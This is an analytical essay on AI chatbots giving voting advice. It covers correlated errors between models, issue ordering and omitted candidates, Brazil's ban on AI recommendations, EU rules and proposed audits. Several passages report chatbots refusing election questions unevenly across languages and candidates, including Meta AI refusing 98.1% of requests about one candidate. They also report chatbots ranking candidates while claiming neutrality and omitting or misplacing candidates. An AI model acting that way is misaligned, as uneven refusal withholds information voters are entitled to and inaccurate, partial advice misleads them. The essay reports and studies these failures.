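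Real advisors should do better than a coin flip, but even a good one can make an electorate less likely to choose the better candidate. In the "miracle of aggregation", 20,000 informed voters outweigh 980,000 who choose at random. If a tenth of the uninformed voters follow an advisor that names the better candidate in nine elections out of ten, these 98,000 people go from being right half the time to being right 90% of the time. But when the advisor is wrong, their votes outnumber those of the informed voters and the worse candidate wins, which almost never happened before. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising this problem in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each person who uses it but leave everyone worse off because its failures happen all at once.

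This example assumes that voters' errors cancel out without the advisor. If Caplan is right that they don't, the advisor looks much better. Suppose uninformed voters favour the worse candidate by 52% to 48%. That candidate wins every time without the advisor, but only one time in ten with it. The strongest argument against a dominant advisor therefore relies on an optimistic view of voters that epistocrats reject.

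Voters also copy their friends and families, but this does less damage. If a million voters consisted of 500,000 couples who always voted alike, the standard deviation of A's share would rise only from 0.05 to 0.07 points, because each couple's error is independent of the others'. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews research showing that large electorates can remain reliable if the average covariance between voters becomes small, as it does when people mainly influence those around them. But a single very influential source limits how accurate the majority can be, however many people vote. In the paper's simulations, networks dominated by a few hubs produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks of local ties. The paper also cites a warning that the correlation between pairs of voters does not alone determine the result,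 since different patterns of influence can produce the same correlation.

An advisor that matches voters to parties doesn't tell everyone to vote the same way, so its mistakes matter if they favour one party. A simpler calculation, whose three inputs are all assumptions, shows what effect such a bias could have.

| Assumption | Voters out of a million |
|---|---|
| 20% consult the same advisor | 200,000 |
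| A quarter of them follow its advice | 50,000 |
| A tilt switches 10% of the followers from Party B to Party A | 5,000 |

If an advisor's mistakes lead half a percent of one million voters to switch from party B to party A, A gains 5,000 votes and B loses 5,000, so the margin moves by 10,000 votes, or one percentage point. If the same number of mistakes were each equally likely to help either party, the margin would typically move by about 140 votes.

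The 10% tilt is realistic for some existing systems, since Gemini's skew towards the AfD in the study by Atkinson and Saproza was about that large. The assumption that 20% consult one advisor is far above current use. If the figure were 5%, close to the share of British voters who had asked any chatbot, the margin would move by a quarter of a point. That would change the result only in very close elections, though under proportional representation it might also decide whether a small party enters parliament.

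### Issues, omissions and refusals

An advisor can also tilt an election without recommending anyone, through the order in which it presents issues. Imagine 1,000 undecided voters, of whom 600 prefer Party A on housing and 600 prefer Party B on migration. Suppose those who prefer the same party on both issues vote for it, and the rest decide on whichever issue the chatbot mentions first. A gets 600 votes if the chatbot starts with housing and 400 if it starts with migration, even if everything it says about both is true and fair.

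*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) measured which parties and issues came up in answers to neutral questions, such as "Who should I vote for", before the 2024 European and American elections. It covered about 4,360 pages of search results and 205 chatbot answers. When Google's American results named an election issue, 83% of the time the issue mattered more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, which nearly everyone cares about, the figure was 62%.

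In Europe, Google mentioned the radical right far more than other parties. The radical right's share of mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 17 above its share of media coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls or past results would predict, but not more than the media did. The American issues ChatGPT chose were closer to what the whole public considered important. On this evidence, voters who moved from Google to a chatbot might have got a more balanced agenda, although the chatbot sample was small and the models are now old.

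The comparison depends on what counts as balance. If parties get attention in proportion to their votes, a new party will struggle to become known, but equal attention would make parties that hardly anyone supports look more popular than they are. Damião and colleagues didn't measure whether the mentions were favourable, so much of the attention to the radical right may have been criticism. But they cite research in which visibility affected votes regardless of tone.

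Leaving out a candidate can matter more than the order of the issues. States United's *AI and Elections* found that chatbots often gave incomplete answers when asked who was running for an office, and that ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its responses. The *Washington Post* tested six chatbots before the 2026 midterms for *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026). Google's AI Mode placed a Maryland address in the wrong congressional district, then said that Steny Hoyer, a Democrat, faced a Republican challenger it didn't name. Hoyer was retiring, and the candidates were Adrian Boafo and Chris Chaffee, so a voter who relied on the answer would have learned neither name.

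Refusing to answer election questions, which companies often treat as the safe choice, affects some voters more than others. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, put election questions to Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages during the 2024 campaigns. The share of questions that safeguards blocked ranged from 93% in English to 23% in Greek. Refusals can also differ between candidates. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) found that Claude 3 Haiku predicted how favourably voters saw Donald Trump but refused to do so for Kamala Harris. These inconsistencies may not be deliberate. But if a popular chatbot answers questions about only one candidate, many thousands of voters will lack the same information about the other, which could help or harm that candidate depending on what the voters would have learned.

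### Would rival chatbots help?

If three equally popular advisors had unrelated tilts of the same typical size, the tilts would partly cancel. By the same formula used for voters, with N = 3, the combined tilt would typically be 58% as large as a single advisor's. If the correlation between the tilts were 0.5, it would still be 82% as large.

Models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The questions weren't about how to vote, and two people answering independently can also fall for the same tempting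 wrong answer. But the result suggests that better models won't automatically make more independent errors.

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, which made ten copies equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten copies trading in a prediction market were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. Ten friends who each consult ChatGPT before discussing an election may likewise have little more than one independent opinion among them.

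Competing chatbots can also rely on the same bad source. The *Washington Post* traced some of the chatbots' mistakes to voter-guide websites that AI had apparently helped to write. One of the sites they cited most, the Ballot Brief, was made largely with AI tools. Another site put a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the error. The site's owner told the newspaper he was "just a guy with a laptop". OpenAI and Anthropic have both made agreements with Democracy Works, an organisation that supplies official voting information. This should make their chatbots more accurate, but a mistake in its data could then reach the users of both.

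However, different companies' systems use noticeably different sources. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined more than 366,000 citations by models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. On a scale where 1 means that two models cite the same news outlets in the same proportions, pairs of models from the same company scored 0.82 to 0.99, and pairs from different companies scored 0.11 to 0.58. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5 hardly ever did and Claude never did, probably in part because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site. But different outlets can share a slant, and in Yang's data the news citations of all three companies' models leaned left.

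*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) offers the best recent evidence on AI models' political positions. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, the researchers asked six models to write essays, speeches and other texts about 107 policy proposals, without saying which side to take. They scored each model's support for each proposal from −2 to +2. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, and ChatGPT was more often neutral. Grok differed most, and its scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of the other models. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.2, near the position of three right-wing parties, while the other five models averaged almost exactly zero.

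A Swede who consulted both Claude and Grok would therefore have found some disagreement, but much less if they had consulted Claude and Gemini. None of the six models was reliably closer to one party than to another after Bruinsma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. That makes a large shared tilt towards one Swedish party less likely, but the study tested writing tasks rather than voting recommendations. In Japan, models from several companies recommended the same party to left-wing voters.

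Accurate advisors should agree about where the parties stand, so agreement between models isn't always a fault. Nathanael Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. For voting advice, it is useful to compare the mistakes that models make about voters whose best match is already known.

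### Editors, public agencies and examiners

Democracies have long accepted some concentrated influence over voters. Millions of people use Wahl-O-Mat before a German election, and all see the same statements. If its makers chose those statements badly, the resulting errors would be at least as correlated as a popular chatbot's. Widespread use of the same AI advisor is therefore not enough reason to object to it.

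| | Can a voter ignore it? | Can opponents see what voters saw? | Who can correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a voter exam | No | Yes, if the state publishes the questions | Parliament and the courts |
| Public agency with a voting advice application | Yes | Yes | The agency, parliament and the courts |
| Newspaper editor | Yes | Yes | The editor, under pressure from readers and rivals |
| Maker of an AI model | Yes | Only by asking similar questions | The company, and governments with power over it |

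An examiner has much more power over each voter than a model-maker does. In the rent-freeze example, the exam took away half the votes and reversed the result. A biased chatbot influences only the people who consult it and believe it, and they can still vote. If an epistocrat had to trust a company either to advise voters or to examine them, advising would be less dangerous.

The model-maker's power is harder to see, though. People who fail a voting exam know they have lost their vote and can campaign against the questions. A newspaper's opponents can read a slanted front page the same morning and reply. Volt took Wahl-O-Mat to court over a limit that anyone could see. A party that chatbots mention too rarely may not find out before polling day, and a company can change its model between conversations.

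Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, want to keep language models out of formal democratic decisions but think they could strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold leaders to account. This distinction explains why voting advice, which belongs to the public sphere, is easier to justify than a voter exam, which is part of the formal process. It doesn't justify letting one company dominate the advice, because free discussion also suffers when most people get their information from the same place. A public agency's tool is not automatically safer, since the government that funds it is usually standing for re-election.

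### Advice from abroad

Most countries rely on advisors that they don't control. All six models in the Swedish study came from abroad, four from American companies, one from China and one from France. Bruinsma and colleagues had picked them because Swedish voters use them most. Erikson calls this a lack of sovereignty over political guidance. A German court could order a German agency to change Wahl-O-Mat, but it would have less influence over a company whose staff, computers and most important regulators are in the United States. Such a company may also have little commercial reason to perfect its advice for a country with a few million voters.

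A foreign-owned model's output doesn't necessarily reflect foreign politics. In the Swedish study, the texts from all six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the country's largest party, although Grok's were almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. The differences were too small to show a real preference, but Bruinsma and colleagues think the results suggest that American and Chinese models represent Swedish parties' positions fairly well.

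Language may be a bigger problem than ideology. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models about voting rules in ten American states. The models answered 71% of the questions accurately and completely in English but only 55% in Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish, even though the rules were the same. Spanish is one of the world's most widely spoken languages, so voters who use smaller ones could easily fare worse still. The uneven blocking in 2024 points to a similar problem, because a safeguard that worked in English often failed in Greek.

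A country could build its own model or adapt one whose weights are public. This would protect it from a foreign company that withdrew its service or gave in to its own government, but it would also make it easier for the domestic government to interfere. For a voter who opposes that government, a foreign chatbot may be more independent. Several advisors under different governments seem safer than a single national one, provided at least some of them work well in the country's language.

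### Can voters correct the errors?

Defenders of the companies can reply that voters can stop using a bad advisor. People do change chatbots. ChatGPT's share of the American app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to Apptopia data that Fortune (2026) reported. Claude's share of web visits rose from 2.3% to 11.5% in the year to October 2026. Many people also use more than one chatbot. About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). In Pew's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), the shares of all adults who used each of seven chatbots add up to 116%, so the average user had more than two.

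But users can't leave a chatbot over a political bias they haven't noticed. Yang examined 1,534 cases in which users compared two answers that both cited news and picked the one they thought was better. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the news sources was significantly associated with their choices. A company might therefore gain few customers by making its voting advice fairer, especially since most people choose a chatbot for work, homework or recipes.

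Chatbots can differ enough in accuracy to make switching worthwhile. In the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the English questions accurately and completely, and Meta's Muse Spark answered 61%. If voters instead switch to the chatbot that agrees with them, conservatives might choose Grok and liberals might choose other chatbots. The chatbots' errors would then offset each other more in the national vote, but each group would hear less that challenged its views.

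A second reply is that voters can remove a bad government at the next election, which does limit the damage. Suppose the margin between two parties varies around zero from election to election, with a standard deviation of five points. A constant one-point tilt would change the winner in about 8% of elections, or roughly once in 50 years if the country votes every four years. A quarter-point tilt would change it in about 2%.

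The correction works best when a government's failures are obvious, such as rising prices or a lost war, and less well when voters ask the same chatbot who was to blame. The tilt may also last, as it did in Japan, where newer models had the same favourite as older ones. However, the losing party has good reason to test the chatbots itself before the next campaign, which costs very little. A referendum may offer no second chance, because a country that votes narrowly to leave the EU might not vote on the question again for decades.

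## Bans, audits and design rules for AI voting advice

Regulators would rather prevent bad AI voting advice than count on voters to remove a government it helped to elect. Brazil has banned AI systems from recommending candidates, while the European Union relies on general rules about AI, online platforms and political advertising. Alternatives to a ban include audits and better-designed advisors.

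### The regulators' case

People who want to restrict AI voting advice argue that nobody should base a vote on advice that others cannot reproduce, explain or appeal against. Eva Simon makes this case in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, written for Liberties, the group that ran the Hungarian audit. She points out that general-purpose chatbots disclose no clear method for matching voters to parties, give different answers to the same question, and face no dedicated public oversight when they advise on elections.

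These faults harm parties as well as voters. A small party that wants to prove a chatbot leaves it out has only screenshots of a few conversations, and the company can reply that other users got different answers. Disclaimers don't solve these problems. In tests by Simon's researchers, ChatGPT and Gemini often opened with a disclaimer that they couldn't say how to vote, then ranked the parties anyway. Simon thinks the disclaimer may have made the advice seem more trustworthy.

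A popular chatbot may repeat the same mistake to thousands of strangers, whereas a friend advises a few people who know her. Nobody wants to ban friends' advice, even though it can't be reproduced or appealed against either. Simon doesn't want to prohibit all AI advice, but she thinks companies should withhold personalised voting advice until they meet high standards of accuracy, transparency, consistency and accountability, and should send voters to official election sites or trusted voting advice applications (VAAs) instead.

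### Brazil's ban

Brazil went further. Its Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which both organises elections and judges disputes about them, approved a ban on 2 March 2026, seven months before a general election. Under TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), companies that offer AI systems may not do the following, even when a user asks:

- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances
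- give opinions, state an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, directly or indirectly

*Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reports that the court wanted to keep algorithms from interfering in voters' free choice. The ban rules out matching and recommending but seems to allow explaining. Explaining is still risky, because any list of candidates has to put somebody first. If a voter asks which candidates for the state assembly want more buses, a list of three names might count as a suggestion. The ban also makes no exception for an AI advisor that ranks parties by a published formula.

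Michelotti and Dourado (2026), in *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election*, point out that the resolution doesn't define chatbots or deal with small technology companies that have no office in Brazil and are hard to trace. They add that because Congress hasn't passed a general AI law, a few judges with limited technical expertise have become the country's main AI regulator.

Lawyers also disagree about how far the court's powers extend. Fernando Neisser, an electoral lawyer quoted in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, says a court resolution cannot create a new penalty or offence, although a 2009 reform gave the court broader authority over digital technology. The ban set no specific penalty. Another lawyer told the news agency AFP that the court could order a daily fine, but companies could challenge the amount.

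### What chatbots did under the ban

When AFP tested chatbots in April, weeks after the ban began, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini still ranked candidates, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). ChatGPT's "honest conclusion" was that the best options were Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema, although Freitas had ruled out running. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva came between second and fifth on the chatbots' lists, while his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, came last or didn't appear.

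Before and after the ban, the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro asked seven chatbots the same dozen questions, such as who was the best candidate for president or for fighting crime. Its *Boca de IA* (2026) gives the share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates.

| Chatbot | March, before the ban | May, after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
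| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

The ban didn't stop the rankings, but it probably didn't increase them either. Meta AI accounts for the whole rise, and the average of the other six fell from 77% to 74%. Meta had replaced its model in April, and the old one had blocked questions about the election. Each chatbot was also asked so few questions that a single answer changes its score by eight or nine percentage points.

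ITS Rio counted any ranking as a violation, even a list of candidates in the order of the latest polls, because no court had yet settled what the ban meant. When the researchers asked Claude for the best candidate, it declined to choose, summarised the polls and suggested comparing the candidates' programmes. That response is very different from ChatGPT's "honest conclusion", and a useful rule would distinguish between the two.

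*Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports on an August study by the campaign group Eko, which found that chatbots were still suggesting candidates. By October they seem to have become more careful. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) describes a survey by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institute, in which chatbots avoided recommending a vote. But answers that mentioned both Lula and Bolsonaro named Lula first 98.7% of the time.

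Caparroz cautions that naming Lula first isn't a sign of political preference. Lula was the sitting president and led many polls, so a chatbot might name him first for the same reasons a newspaper would. Companies could still easily remove the pattern by having software randomize the order of candidates in each conversation.

### Compliance plans and the fine on Meta

The resolution also required internet companies to submit compliance plans with deadlines and measurable indicators. The court set the detailed terms only on 27 July, in TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026), which covers generative AI, social networks and search engines. Mendes (2026), in *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA*, reports that eleven platforms filed plans, which included ways to avoid recommending a vote. Souza (2026), in *Empresa criadora do ChatGPT apresenta plano de conformidade para as Eleições 2026*,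 reports that OpenAI built its plan around ChatGPT.

On 9 September, less than four weeks before the first round, the court was still reviewing the plans, according to Estadão Conteúdo (*Empresa criadora do ChatGPT apresenta plano de conformidade para as Eleições 2026*, 2026). Jornal de Brasília reported that prosecutors were investigating technology companies and had asked the court about its meetings with AI platforms (*Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*, 2026). Later that month, Archegas described a project that found electoral courts were having difficulty applying the new AI rules (*Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?*, 2026).

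The court's usual methods don't suit chatbots. Neisser told Courthouse News that the court can get illegal content taken down within an hour or two, partly because it has had agreements with social media companies since 2018. It had no such relationship with OpenAI. Removing content quickly also achieves little when the content is a chatbot's answer that one voter has already read.

The court's best-documented action involving a chatbot arose from a coalition of parties' complaint that Meta was restricting the reach of the coalition's campaign material. On 17 October, between the two rounds of the presidential election, a majority of the judges backed an order that Meta treat the candidates equally or pay R$500,000 a day, according to Agência Brasil's *Eleições* (2026). One of the order's seventeen instructions required Meta AI to apply the same criteria to both candidates.

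That instruction was necessary because, by Meta's own data, its chatbot had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other before Meta corrected the problem (TSE, *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, 2026). In November, after the runoff, the judges unanimously fined Meta R$7.5 million (Emerenciano, *TSE condena Meta a pagar R$ 7,5 milhões por falhas eleitorais*, 2026). The fine was for late, incomplete and opaque compliance with the whole order, which was mostly about advertisements and posts. It was not for giving voting advice, and the judges found no proof that Meta had meant to favour a candidate.

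Companies that fear a ban on advice will be tempted to refuse more questions, and those refusals can be unequal. Meta AI refused questions about one candidate far more often than questions about the other. Testers could have found this gap in an afternoon by asking twenty questions about each candidate. They would typically have received five refusals for one and nineteen or twenty for the other.

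### Three European laws

The European Union has no ban like Brazil's, but its AI Act imposes strict duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include those intended to influence how people vote in elections or referendums. Providers must manage risks, keep records, document how the system works and ensure that it is accurate enough for its purpose. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

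The word "intended" may exclude the most popular advisors. It refers to the use the provider has in mind, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A tool like keus.nl, built to advise Dutch voters, seems to fit the category, though its creator could argue that it was meant to inform people rather than influence them. OpenAI could argue more easily that ChatGPT is a general assistant and falls outside the category. The Dutch interior minister appears to accept this distinction in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (2026). He mentions the high-risk category but adds that national law gives him too little basis to regulate the other chatbots that people use as voting aids.

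If that reading is right, the law creates a bad incentive. A developer who builds a careful advisor and advertises it for elections takes on the strict duties, while a company whose chatbot advises far more people can avoid them by disclaiming that use. It would make more sense to base the duties on whether a company knows that many people use its product for voting advice.

The Act still covers large chatbots in part. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce foreseeable harm to democratic processes, whatever they intend the models for. The EU's AI Office already supervises this duty, but it sets no standard for how accurate voting advice must be.

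The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections. Simon notes that chatbots don't fit neatly into either category, because they write a personalized answer instead of listing pages or hosting posts.

The third law has required political advertisements in the EU to carry a label and a transparency notice since 10 October 2025, and it restricts the use of personal data to target them. This should help if a party pays for a place in a chatbot's answer, but not if the chatbot favours the party without payment. Enforcement has also been difficult. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, decided to stop accepting political ads, yet researchers still found some on large platforms before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026. The Dutch interior ministry, BZK (2026), explains that the Netherlands could do little about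 this because each company answers to the country where it has its main office, often Ireland.

### The Dutch inquiry

Dutch governments previously stayed out of voting aids to remain neutral in election debates. In March 2026 the minister told parliament that no Dutch authority could act against an AI voting aid that was unreliable, opaque or hard to understand. He announced an inquiry into whether the government could and should help ensure that voting aids meet these standards, and planned to report on it with his evaluation of the municipal elections. Meanwhile, he was talking to AI companies and warning voters, and he advised political parties that found mistakes to contact the makers directly.

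His caution is understandable, since ministers belong to some of the parties that voting aids rank. But a government could regulate how these aids operate without deciding which party suits which voter. For example, it could require every voting aid to publish its method, include all the parties on the ballot and correct a proven error within a day. An independent electoral authority could enforce such rules more credibly than a minister.

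### What the companies promise

AI companies have also made promises. OpenAI told AFP that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates, and in its 2026 election policy it adds that it monitors bias to keep answers politically neutral. ChatGPT broke the first promise when it ranked Freitas and Zema in April. It did better in the United States that autumn, when it told the West Virginian voter interviewed by NPR that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates by criteria he chose. When one Senate candidate had published little on immigration, it didn't assume without evidence that she held standard Democratic positions. Hall recommends this kind of honesty about uncertainty.

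Anthropic promises balanced answers on political topics. This doesn't obviously rule out recommendations, because a chatbot could help a socialist and a conservative equally well by naming a different party for each. Claude told a liberal Democrat to vote for Karen Bass when asked how to keep a Republican from advancing. Such advice breaks Brazil's rule, though it may be consistent with Anthropic's promise.

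Google told AFP that Gemini's answers respond to users' prompts and don't necessarily reflect the company's views. That may be true, but it gives voters no standard to hold Gemini to, even when its recommendations favour one party, as they favoured the AfD in Germany.

Companies' promises mostly concern favouritism and direct recommendations, but many of the failures found in audits involved matching voters poorly with parties. ChatGPT could keep all its neutrality promises and still give a Tisza supporter match percentages that leave out Tisza. Companies could make their promises easier to check by publishing how often their chatbots identify the right party, broken down by party.

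### Remedies short of a ban

Erikson would have companies write policies on voting advice and let independent auditors check both the policies and the quality of the advice. She would prefer a politically independent agency to oversee the audits. Until one exists, universities or civil society groups could do the work if governments or companies gave them money and data. As a long-term solution, governments could instead require companies to hire independent auditors, as the EU does under the Digital Services Act. She expects few voters to read the results but thinks news coverage would pressure companies.

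Audits can expose a skew that no single user would notice, provided they apply the standard to each party separately. Auditors should also check that refusals are equal across parties. But an audit in June doesn't cover a new model that the company introduces in September, so auditors would have to repeat the main tests during the campaign. An auditor chosen and paid by the company may also hesitate to fail its model.

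Each party could file its positions with the electoral authority in a standard machine-readable format, alongside the official list of candidates. A new party would then be as easy to find as an old one. In Brazil, ITS Rio found that chatbots hardly ever mentioned candidates with little support in the polls, and that DeepSeek placed the presidential hopeful Ronaldo Caiado in a party he had left. An official file would make both errors easy to avoid, but parties could still file popular positions that they don't mean.

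Restricting an advisor to fixed sources, as was done with BallotBot, also keeps it from relying on whatever it finds online. In the Brazilian tests, Meta AI repeated slogans from supporters' social media posts, and Perplexity cited odds from Polymarket, a betting site. Betting odds may indicate who is likely to win, but not who would serve a voter best. Fixed sources would also make it harder for campaigns to plant material. But an advisor limited to manifestos has no information about broken promises, so someone has to add voting records and independent research, and decide what to include.

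Companies could also publish the instructions they give their chatbots about elections, with the date of every change. This would expose an order to praise one candidate, and journalists could compare the instructions with the answers. Publishing the instructions wouldn't reveal what a model had learned in training, so a chatbot with fair instructions could still favour one party. Auditors would need access to the company's systems to confirm that it used the published text.

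Several rival advisors would make voters less vulnerable to one company's mistakes. When someone asks how to vote, a chatbot could link to a voting advice application (VAA) and to another advisor. But different models often make the same mistake, and many people will stop at the first answer.

These remedies work better together. Suppose a chatbot talks to Marta, the voter who wanted to keep the district hospital open, checks that it has understood her priorities, and passes them to software that applies a published formula to the parties' official positions. The ranking then meets the regulators' demands because the same inputs always produce the same result, Marta can see why one party came first, and a party can demand a correction if its entry is wrong. The conversation before it doesn't meet those demands, and the chatbot could still influence which issues Marta thinks of. Brazil's ban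 would probably still prohibit this advisor because it ranks parties.

### What a ban costs

Erikson thinks Brazil needed to act but objects that its blanket ban ignores chatbots' ability to engage voters at their own level of knowledge and interest. Voters are likely to lose the most in contests that get little news coverage. In October, Brazilians voted for a president, governors, senators and members of two legislatures. A voter can learn about presidential candidates from television, but she may have no guide other than a chatbot to the many candidates for her state assembly.

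A ban could hurt voters who have no other guide even if it did no harm overall. In an invented example, 50,000 people want a chatbot's advice, and 10,000 of them have no other guide. The advice moves 600 of these 10,000 to a party that suits them better and 200 to one that suits them worse. The other 40,000 could rely on friends, newspapers or a VAA, and for them the chatbot improves 400 votes and worsens 800. A ban would prevent 1,000 improvements and 1,000 mistakes, so the total number of well-matched votes would stay the same. But there would be 400 fewer among the people with no other guide and 400 more among the rest.

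The actual harm from a ban may be smaller at present, because few people ask chatbots how to vote, and chatbots know least about the obscure contests where voters most need help. A voter whose chatbot recommends a party that isn't standing, as some chatbots did in the Netherlands, might be better off with no advice. This is a good argument for a temporary ban where nobody has collected reliable information about the candidates, but it weakens once somebody has.

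A ban doesn't save regulators much work, either. Brazil's court could find out whether chatbots were obeying the ban only if somebody tested them, and the same tests could have measured the quality of their advice. Regulators could therefore let every chatbot explain the parties' positions, but let a chatbot match voters with parties only if it passes a test for each party on the ballot. If a chatbot failed during the campaign, the regulator could order the company to turn off matching for that election and send users to an advisor that had passed.
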